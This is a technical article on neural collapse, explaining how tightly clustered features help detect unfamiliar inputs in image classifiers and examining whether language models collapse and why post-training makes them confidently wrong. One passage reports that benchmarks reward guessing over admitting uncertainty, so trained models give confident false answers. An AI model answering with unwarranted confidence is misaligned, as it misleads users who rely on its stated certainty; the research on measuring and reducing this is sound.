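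The 0.2 limit is only an indirect guide to feature collapse. In the vehicle example, differences in shape could keep the within-class share above 0.2 even if colour had disappeared. Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test whether their method separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones. An intermediate layer can help only if it still contains the information. If the first layer has dropped colour, a detector has to use the photograph or another network to find that the truck is purple.

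## Why collapsed features often help to detect unfamiliar inputs

Feature collapse hides an unfamiliar input by giving it the features of a familiar one. Neural collapse, by contrast, often makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. As the features of familiar inputs draw together, they leave more of the feature space empty, and a detector can flag an unfamiliar input that lands there.

### The space around tight clusters

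In the toy network, the class means are at −3.5 and 3.5 along the first feature. Suppose new photographs of cars and trucks scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 1, while photographs of other things are spread evenly between −7 and 7. A monitor that accepts everything within 1.96 units of a class mean then accepts 95% of the cars and trucks and 56% of the other photographs. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the limit is reduced to 0.196 units, the monitor still accepts 95% of the cars and trucks but only 5.6% of the other photographs.

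The *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing gives a miss rate of 95%. Papers usually call this rate FPR95, but Yang, Kar and colleagues used that name for the share of familiar images wrongly flagged.

The toy calculation assumes that the other photographs stay where they are while the vehicles move closer together. This is plausible because training acts directly only on the training examples. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, give another reason to expect unfamiliar inputs near the origin. The class means must spread outwards in different directions to form a simplex frame, which requires long feature vectors, but the loss does nothing to lengthen the features of inputs from outside the training data.

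*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) plotted the features of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 along the two directions in which the features of familiar images varied most. Familiar images formed separate clusters, while textures, house numbers and the ImageNet-O photographs lay around the origin.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant guess

Features near the origin also make a network less confident. In the toy network, features of (0, 0) give car and truck 50% each. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a general tendency of this kind. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs drift towards the best constant guess, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input:

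$$f^*=\arg\min_f\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

With cross-entropy, this guess is each class's frequency in the training data. For ten classes of equal size, this is 10% each, the least confident prediction possible.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. That model's average confidence is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and approaches 1 when they are easy to tell apart. Across eight image and text datasets and three loss functions, the main network's outputs were generally closer to the constant guess on more unfamiliar sets. One set contained only product reviews by new users that the network had misclassified.

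According to Kang and colleagues, the constants added at each layer dominate the network's output for unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies the intermediate features by a weight matrix before adding these constants. Training inputs produce features that lie mostly along the few directions the weights amplify. Unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further with each later layer. When the researchers calculated what a trained network would output from the constants alone, the result was close to the best constant guess.

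They also proved a version for simplified networks without constants in the hidden layers. When such a network is deep and wide, gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. An input whose features have almost no component along that direction in even one layer gets an output close to zero.

The drift can make a system cautious without a separate detector. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained it to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining has the highest reward in the best constant guess. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which cannot abstain, kept naming a class.

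The tendency has exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits lengthened the intermediate features and moved the outputs further from the constant guess. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network trained to estimate age. Its age estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces had the opposite effect, as expected. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains something the network learned to detect.

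Mathematically, short features give low confidence only if the training classes are also fairly balanced and the logit scale is moderate. If 99% of the training photographs show trucks, the best constant guess is "truck" with 99% confidence. Large enough weights turn even short features into large logits. A detector that measures the features themselves could still pick up that they are short.

### Detectors built on the collapsed geometry

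NECO, the detector of Ben Ammar and colleagues, measures how much of an input's feature vector lies in the directions that familiar inputs use. It takes the $d$ directions in which the training features vary most, which after collapse are the directions that separate the class means, and projects the features onto them with a matrix $P$:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}$$

A value near 1 indicates a familiar input. In the toy network, only the first feature separates the classes. A truck with features (3.5, 0.3) scores 0.996, and a dog with features (0.5, 2) scores 0.24. The purple slide from the earlier example, with features (3.5, 0), scores exactly 1 and passes as a truck.

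NECO relies on a pattern that Ben Ammar and colleagues propose as a fifth part of neural collapse. Late in training, the average feature vector of an unfamiliar dataset becomes almost perpendicular to every class mean. They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. They also proved that if this pattern, NC1 and NC2 all hold, the average unfamiliar feature vector has a NECO score of zero.

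The average of several inputs can satisfy the condition even when no single input does. Suppose half the dogs in a set have features (3.5, 1) and the other half have (−3.5, 1). Their average, (0, 1), is perpendicular to both class means and scores zero, but each dog scores 0.96. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover individual inputs, so the case for NECO depends on its test results.

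NECO performs well on average. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an average AUROC of 0.913 over two unfamiliar datasets, against 0.886 for softmax confidence, and lowered the miss rate from 57% to 39%. On ImageNet, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiplied the NECO score by the largest logit. Compared with using the largest logit alone, this lowered the miss rate from 33.1% to 27.5% for one vision transformer and from 67.2% to 59.2% for another, SwinV2. The method worked less well on a third transformer, DeiT, which learns partly by imitating another network. They suspect that this kind of training changes the geometry of the features.

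Liu and Qin's detector uses the classifier's weights as well. If NC1 and NC3 hold, a training example's features, measured from the global mean, approach a multiple of the weight vector of its predicted class $c$:

$$h-\mu_G\;\to\;\frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}{\|w_c\|}\,w_c$$

The detector therefore checks whether a new input's features point in the same direction as $w_c$. It uses an angle rather than a distance, because the multiple is hard to estimate in a network that has not fully collapsed. It then adds the length of the features, measured as the sum of their absolute values:

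$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\|w_c\|+\alpha\|h\|_1$$

In the toy network with $\alpha=0.01$, a truck at (3.5, 0.3) scores 1.034 and a dog at (0.5, 2) scores 0.268. An input at (0.35, 0.03) points in the same direction as the truck, so its angle can't distinguish it from the truck, but its shorter feature vector lowers its score to 1.000.

On ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 had looser clusters, the length term raised the detector's average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets from 0.844 to 0.886, compared with 0.816 for softmax confidence. It made no difference for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the detector's 0.905 was only slightly above the 0.898 of softmax confidence. Other methods did better on each benchmark. The distance to the nearest training examples reached 0.922 on CIFAR-10, and SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the logits, reached 0.903 on ImageNet. Liu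 and Qin claim that their method does reasonably well on both, with almost no extra computation.

None of their networks had collapsed completely. In one CIFAR-10 training run, their score separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.944 at epoch 50, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence. The useful geometry thus appears well before the end of a long run, but this result doesn't show that further training improves detection.

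A 2026 method uses the distances to all the classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that a familiar input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an unfamiliar one tends to have more similar distances to every class. They scale the features to length 1, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ to each class mean, and add the variance of these distances to the usual score:

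$$S(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\,[d_c(x)]$$

The three-class example of cars, trucks and buses shows the effect with ordinary squared distances. An input at the truck mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 to the class means, with a variance of 2. If an input is equally far from all three means, the variance is zero.

If the class means form an exact simplex frame of radius $R$ around the origin, the variance turns out to measure almost the same thing as NECO. For features $\hat h$ of length 1, the squared distance to class $c$ is $1+R^2-2\,\hat h\cdot\mu_c$, and only the last term differs between classes. The $K$ dot products add up to zero, and their squares add up to $\frac{K R^2}{K-1}\|P\hat h\|^2$, where $P$ projects onto the directions that the means span. Therefore

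$$\mathrm{Var}_c=\frac{4R^2}{K-1}\,\|P\hat h\|^2$$

The last factor is the square of the NECO ratio. An input halfway between the truck direction and a direction that no class uses keeps half its squared length after projection, so its variance is 1 instead of 2. MahaVar's actual distances also depend on the spread of the training features, so the match is only approximate.

Adding the variance raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886 and cut the miss rate from 47.4% to 44.7%, averaged over three ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar datasets. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.599, so detection still depends mostly on the distance to the nearest class. AUROC rose by about 0.012 for the networks with 2,048 and 1,024 features, but by 0.003 for the one with 768, which is too few for a simplex frame of 1,000 classes. This fits Kim and Yoon's explanation, although three networks are too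 few to establish a trend.

### Varying collapse inside one network

Good results from detectors inspired by neural collapse do not prove that more collapse would improve detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) tested whether it would by comparing layers and by building networks with one loosely clustered stage and one tightly clustered stage.

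They began with a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. At several layers, they measured three things: NC1, how well the features supported detection of unfamiliar images, and how well the features transferred to new classes. To measure transfer, they froze the features, trained a small new classifier on them to recognise another dataset's classes, and recorded its error rate. Stronger collapse was correlated with better detection (0.77) and with worse transfer (0.60). But later layers are usually both more collapsed and more specialised, so comparing layers can't isolate the effect of collapse.

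Their own design separates the two purposes. An encoder computes general features, a *projector* of two further layers transforms them, and a linear classifier assigns the label. To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a penalty that grows when two examples in a training batch have nearly the same features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|$$

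Here $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's output for example $n$, scaled to length 1. If two outputs coincide, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty becomes infinite, so complete collapse is impossible. The projector, by contrast, is designed to encourage tight clusters. Its weights are set to simplex frames and never trained, and its output is scaled to length 1.

Detection used the energy score, $\log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which is high when at least one logit is large. The table shows averages over eight unfamiliar datasets. Lower is better in the last two columns.

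| Network and stage | NC1 | Miss rate | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed stage detected unfamiliar images better and transferred worse. This trade-off makes sense because the two tasks need different information. A network trained on cars and trucks can detect birds if it places them outside the vehicle clusters. A new classifier that learns bird species from the network's features also needs the differences between birds, which the network may have discarded. Better detection can also be compatible with the theorems on lost information. Discarding information limits the best possible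 detector, but simple detectors may use what remains more effectively when the familiar clusters are tight.

Experiments that changed one component at a time give stronger evidence. Replacing a trainable projector with the fixed one lowered NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and the miss rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. Scaling the projector's output to length 1 lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and the miss rate from 68.9% to 65.1%. In the encoder, batch normalization rescales features using statistics of the training batch. Replacing it with a method that treats each image separately raised NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18 and cut transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%.

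In other comparisons, more collapsed features (lower NC1) did not improve detection. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1, 0.375, but missed 87.4% of the unfamiliar images. Doubling the projector's width lowered NC1 to 0.32 but raised the miss rate to 69.7%. In ViT-Tiny, the new design missed fewer unfamiliar images than an ordinary network (83.2% against 90.2%) even though its final features were less collapsed. The degree of collapse is therefore only one influence on detection.

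The absolute results are also poor. Even the best network missed 65% of unfamiliar images. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 missed 94.9% and 97.4%, no better than guessing, so they were easy to improve on. Label smoothing may be one cause, since it can distort the size of the top logits and Harun and colleagues used it throughout. Their comparisons also used a single detection score, and a different score might respond differently to collapse.

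### Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data

Detection is hardest when an unfamiliar input resembles the training data. Researchers call such inputs *near* and obviously foreign ones *far*. The table gives AUROCs from Liu and Qin's tests of two networks, each on one near and one far dataset. SSB-hard contains photographs of new classes that resemble ImageNet ones, and iNaturalist contains nature photographs.

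| Detector | CIFAR-10 network: CIFAR-100 (near) | CIFAR-10 network: textures (far) | ImageNet network: SSB-hard (near) | ImageNet network: iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.884 |
| Nearest training examples | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.626 | 0.864 |
| NECO | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.748 | 0.924 |
| Liu and Qin | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.739 | 0.970 |

The empty space left by collapse is most useful for detecting inputs that already look unlike the training classes. Liu and Qin's detector improved on softmax confidence by 0.086 for iNaturalist but by only 0.018 for SSB-hard. Averaged over its three ImageNet networks, MahaVar missed 16% of the iNaturalist photographs and 76% of those in SSB-hard. In Ben Ammar and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.773 to 0.886 but lowered it for CIFAR-10 images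 from 0.754 to 0.703.

Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty is inherent in this kind of detector, because it measures whether an input's features look odd or whether the network is unsure of the label, not whether the input comes from an unfamiliar source. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

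Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of the problem lies in the features. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its designers don't know which unfamiliar inputs it will receive. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar photographs of other classes, and its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest version of DinoV2. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 irreducible, which is too strong, since a detector with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't.

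The choice of directions was a second source of error. The researchers searched for which of the main directions of variation worked best with the Mahalanobis distance for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset. Using only those directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse. This is a problem for NECO too, because it has to choose its directions using only the familiar data.

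Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one bell-shaped distribution per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This made the distributions fit familiar images worse but detect unfamiliar ones better. Detection depends on how common an input's features are among familiar data, and also on how common they are among the unfamiliar inputs that will actually arrive.

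Scores based on the network's uncertainty mistake some familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, and some unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network may be unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, such scores were close to chance because the network was as confident as it was on familiar images.

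Giving a network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training helps only if they resemble the ones it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In another experiment, training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a broad collection of other images improved most detection results, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the original ten classes, which the network should still have recognised.

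### Different networks, different best detectors

The usefulness of class means also depends on the network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared more than 20 scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer further trained on each dataset. The familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its fine and its broad labels, and Tiny-ImageNet. They used CLIP, a separate network trained on captioned images, to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far. They then identified which scores were statistically tied for best in each setting.

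With VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit did well on datasets similar to the training data. On less similar datasets, the best scores used the direction of the class means, the distance to a decision boundary or the nearest training examples. Other scores worked better with the vision transformer, especially one based on gradients and one that measures how badly a summary of the training features reconstructs a new input.

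Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's measurements suggest that the ranking changed because the two networks had collapsed to different degrees. VGG-13's features on Tiny-ImageNet were close to full collapse, so each class mean described its class well. The vision transformer had collapsed less, and its class means and weight vectors were less well aligned. But the networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which difference changed the ranking. They also did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining had included classes that they later treated as unfamiliar.

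Training can matter even when the architecture stays the same. Liu and Qin tested SCALE on one ViT-B transformer, and Kim and Yoon tested it on another, using the same five unfamiliar datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.941 in the first test and 0.686 in the second. A benchmark result for one network is therefore weak evidence about a differently trained one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested error detection separately from OOD detection. When measuring how well a score separated familiar from unfamiliar images, they excluded familiar images the network had misclassified, so that flagging those errors would not improve the result. On familiar images, scores computed from the softmax probabilities were best at ranking errors below correct answers for both networks, ahead of the specialised OOD detectors.

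The toy network's wrong-cluster error, the pickup truck at (−3.5, 0.02), shows why a detector that catches unfamiliar inputs may still miss errors. The truck's feature vector is long, points along the car weight vector, and lies almost entirely in the direction that separates the classes, so Liu and Qin's detector and NECO both score it like an ordinary car.

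## Whether language models collapse, and what their confident errors look like

A language model is also a classifier. It takes a stretch of text, the *context*, and predicts which *token* (a word or piece of a word) comes next, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. In principle, the features of all contexts followed by "truck" could shrink to a single point, as the features of truck photographs do in an image classifier.

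### Why next-token prediction resists collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four usual conditions for neural collapse that language models don't meet. The models' vocabularies, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1, are far too large for the class means to form a simplex frame. Some tokens are much more common than others. Developers rarely train for more than a few passes over the data, so training stops long before the model fits it. The same context can also have several correct continuations.

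This last condition is the hardest to get around. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over half the texts begin "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Identical contexts have identical feature vectors, so the vector for this opening belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other tokens that follow the phrase. Those classes could all shrink to points only if they shared the same point, and then the model could never tell them apart.

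Ambiguity also limits confidence. For this opening, the loss is lowest when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.75. If one other token accounted for the remaining quarter, the best gap between the two logits would be ln 3, or about 1.1, and a larger gap would increase the loss. There is no such limit for a photograph with one fixed label. Carrell and colleagues also found that overconfidence largely disappeared in image classifiers that saw new images in every epoch, a setup that resembles training on a huge body of text. The limit and this finding both suggest that a language model should be fairly well calibrated after this first stage of training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that such models are, at least on multiple-choice questions.

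### Partial collapse in 230 small models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, which contains 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had 64 to 1,024 features and 1 to 12 attention layers. Most comparisons varied these sizes, the number of epochs (1, 3 or 10) and the strength of weight decay.

Larger models and longer training brought the features closer to some parts of the collapsed pattern. Within-class spread fell, and the model more often predicted the token whose class mean was nearest. The class means spread more evenly in all directions, but the weight vectors did not line up with them. More weight decay strengthened the pattern, as it does in image classifiers.

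Models closer to collapse also predicted new text better. To separate this from the effect of size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest class mean accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss. Within-class spread accounted for 19%, and that result was barely statistically significant. Wu and Papyan did not examine the models' errors separately.

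Their measure of spread has a weakness. For two tokens $c$ and $c'$ with within-class variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}$$

Doubling the length of every feature vector multiplies the measure's numerator by 4 and its denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though the classes are no tighter relative to the distances between them. The class means did get longer in wider and longer-trained models, so part of the reported fall in spread may only reflect this growth.

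### How much spread large models keep

Abrahao (2026) found that the same kind of measure had produced a false trend in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. The new version uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on length. It covers 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and uses features from the second-to-last layer.

Abrahao sorted the tokens into ten categories with similar means, then split the variance into three parts: differences between contexts followed by the same token, between tokens in the same category, and between categories. These are the results for four of the models:

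| Model | Same token, different contexts | Tokens within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

If collapse were complete, the representation of every context would equal its token's mean. In Pythia-6.9B, a typical context is about 2.8 times as far from its token's mean as that mean is from the centre of all the data. Larger models were not consistently more collapsed.

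Saved versions of the Pythia models also show no steady late shrinkage. The share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

### What the lower bound rules out

Abrahao argues that this spread is information the model needs, not unfinished collapse. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she". Let $u$ be the difference between their weight vectors. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, the probability of "he" rather than "she" is $q=1/(1+e^{-u\cdot h})$. If every context in the category had the same features $h$, this probability would always be the same, and the model couldn't use the fact that one story is about a boy and another about a girl.

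Let $I$ be the information that the context gives the model about the choice between the two tokens, and $\bar q$ the average of $q$. If $u$ has length at most $R$, the average squared distance $D$ of the features from the category's mean satisfies

$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

The proof has three steps. A standard inequality gives $\mathrm{Var}(q)\ge\bar q(1-\bar q)I$, so the probability has to vary if the context is informative. The curve that turns $u\cdot h$ into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so $\mathrm{Var}(u\cdot h)\ge 16\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$. Finally, $u\cdot h$ can vary only if the features do, which gives $R^2D\ge\mathrm{Var}(u\cdot h)$.

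If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, the context carries 0.37 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the variance of $u\cdot h$ must be at least 1.47. It is actually 4.8, because the logit gap is 2.2 in half the contexts and −2.2 in the other half.

Abrahao checked the lower bound on the variance of $u\cdot h$ for 286 pairs of tokens in four models. The bound is a proved inequality, so it held every time, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum it allows. In a more informative test, the amount of context one model needed to choose among the tokens of a grammatical category predicted how far apart another model placed those tokens, with a median rank correlation of 0.76.

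The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. Abrahao proved it only for categories of two tokens and conjectures that a similar bound holds for larger ones. The bound is on the spread of a whole category, so it could still hold if the features of every "he" context were at one point and those of every "she" context at another. Ambiguous contexts, such as "Once upon a time", rule out this token-by-token collapse. Neither argument prevents two contexts with the same predicted probabilities from having the same features, so a question that a model gets wrong could still look internally like one it gets right.

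### Confidence after post-training

Pretrained models often lose their good calibration during *post-training*, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour answers people preferred over ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct.

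Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 14–20% on multiple-choice questions in models trained on preferences. Further training on questions from the relevant subject cut the ECE to 2.4–6.5%. They attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the model favours an answer more strongly than people did. This kind of collapse concerns the output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the features have moved together.

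In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one Llama-3.1-8B model through each stage, using 22,267 factual questions. They define confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The last column below is the share of wrong answers among those with at least 95% confidence.

| Stage | Right, at least 95% confident | Wrong, at least 95% confident | Share wrong among confident answers |
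|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident correct answers also became much more common. A larger logit scale could produce both changes, because it lifts less reliable answers above a fixed confidence threshold even if their ranking stays the same.

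In five other comparisons of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, Huang and colleagues report that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after instruction tuning. Their tables all show an increase, but its size sometimes differs between tables. For Qwen3-8B, it is 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. The tables are also inconsistent on whether accuracy rose or fell. The chat format explains only part of the increase. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before instruction tuning and 1,630 after it, and it still made 864 when the researchers removed the format.

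The evidence is mixed on whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how evenly they spread over the groups. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. In 68% of the confident errors, repeated sampling kept producing the same false answer. But their counts for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B imply an AUROC of 0.72 from knowing only whether confidence is above 95%. That model's confidence was therefore still useful for finding errors, although its values had become less trustworthy.

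### Why post-training raises confidence

The loss used in DPO has the same shape as the logistic loss, which makes the weights of an image classifier grow without limit. For each pair of answers it is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A larger $\Delta$ always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a point where the gap is large enough.

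Huang and colleagues tested this by training a Mistral-7B model on the same preferences for ten epochs. Between the first and eighth epochs, its confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then capped the gap in the loss, with a lower cap where the starting model was uncertain. At the eighth epoch, this version made 1,559 confident errors and was still 47.6% accurate. But after one epoch the cap had prevented only 39 confident errors, so it mainly helps when preference training is unusually long. It made little difference to Qwen3-8B, in which the gap between the top two logits did not keep growing.

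Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to the incentives that tests create. Most tests give language models no credit for admitting uncertainty. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has the higher expected score. Developers who train for such tests therefore reward guessing.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning compresses features, making them less diverse, and suggests this may explain poor calibration. It also found that label smoothing reduces calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In image classifiers, though, label smoothing made confidence scores worse at ranking errors below correct answers.

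### Wrong answers that are no more fragile

If confident errors came from unstable internal calculations, a monitor could find them by disturbing the input slightly and watching for large changes. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, tested this idea on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using yes-or-no factual questions. For each question, Okutomi added a small amount of random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, did this 40 times, and calculated the average distance the model's internal vectors moved, divided by the size of the noise.

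At the final layer, the vectors for confidently wrong items moved 2.2% further than those for confidently correct ones in Llama-3.1, 0.4% further in Qwen2.5 and 6.1% further in a version of DeepSeek-R1. For the first two models, the 95% confidence intervals lay between −10% and 10%, the range Okutomi had set for treating the groups as equivalent. The DeepSeek result was inconclusive. These results are evidence against using how far the vectors move to detect errors, at least for small random changes.

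The experiment is weaker evidence that the wrong answers themselves were stable, because it measured how far the vectors moved and not whether the answer changed. The main set of answers and confidence ratings came from a different model, gpt-4.1-mini. It is unclear whether the paper sorted the questions into right and wrong using the three tested models' own answers. If it didn't, the comparison provides little information about those models' errors.

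Okutomi proposed representational compression as one possible reason for stable errors, but did not measure it. In this account, the differences that would reveal the truth have shrunk so much that small changes to the input leave the model in the same wrong region. The errors could also be stable because Qwen2.5 has very large internal vectors and its layers rescale them before using them, so noise of a fixed size has less effect.

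To test the compression hypothesis, Okutomi suggests measuring the *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies substantially. If $p_j$ is the share of the variance along direction $j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Bigr)$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction carries 97% of the variance and the others carry 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. But the vectors still vary in four directions, so a low effective rank cannot prove that information is gone. Okutomi also suggests testing directly how well the vectors separate true statements from false ones, which would be more decisive.

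### What post-training does to unused information

Post-training might instead remove the information that would expose an error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, distinguish three things that can happen to information the new training doesn't reward:

| Outcome | Can a simple classifier still read it? | Does it still affect the model's choice? | Share of the variance |
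|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No | No | Any |
| Rerouted | Yes | No | Any |
| Rescaled | Yes | Yes | Smaller |

The researchers trained small networks to predict sequences generated by a process with two hidden variables, then post-trained them on a task that rewarded knowledge of only one. Because they had designed the process, they knew exactly what information about the other variable each network should contain.

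In transformers without weight decay, information about the unrewarded variable that helped predict the next token stayed at least 90% as readable as before, even where its share of the variance fell a thousandfold. After supervised fine-tuning, the network had rerouted this information without erasing it. The information was still 98% as readable, but its effect on the model's choices had dropped to 15% of the original level.

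Erasure required strong weight decay and 50,000 training steps, ten times the usual number. It affected only information that was not needed to earn the reward or predict the next token. This agrees with the mathematics of neural collapse in image classifiers, where a penalty on the features removes differences that don't reduce the rest of the loss. If the result carries over from small networks, language models would have to train under unusual pressure to lose information this way.

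The same experiments suggest how post-training can raise confidence without adding knowledge. Reinforcement learning often includes an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. With a reward $r(a)$ for output $a$ and an anchor of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the pretrained model's probability. Two outputs with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Without an anchor, nothing holds those odds in place. In tests with two Qwen3 models, Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the log-odds between equally rewarded letters grew ten to twenty times as large. A tenfold increase turns a 60% preference for one of two letters into about 98%, although the reward gave no reason to prefer it.

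They also compared three pairs of released Qwen models before and after post-training, using artificial sequences. The effective rank in the later layers fell by 12–19%, but the information their classifiers could extract about the sequences changed little. These tests covered models with at most four billion parameters and did not measure whether the models retained signs that their factual answers were wrong.

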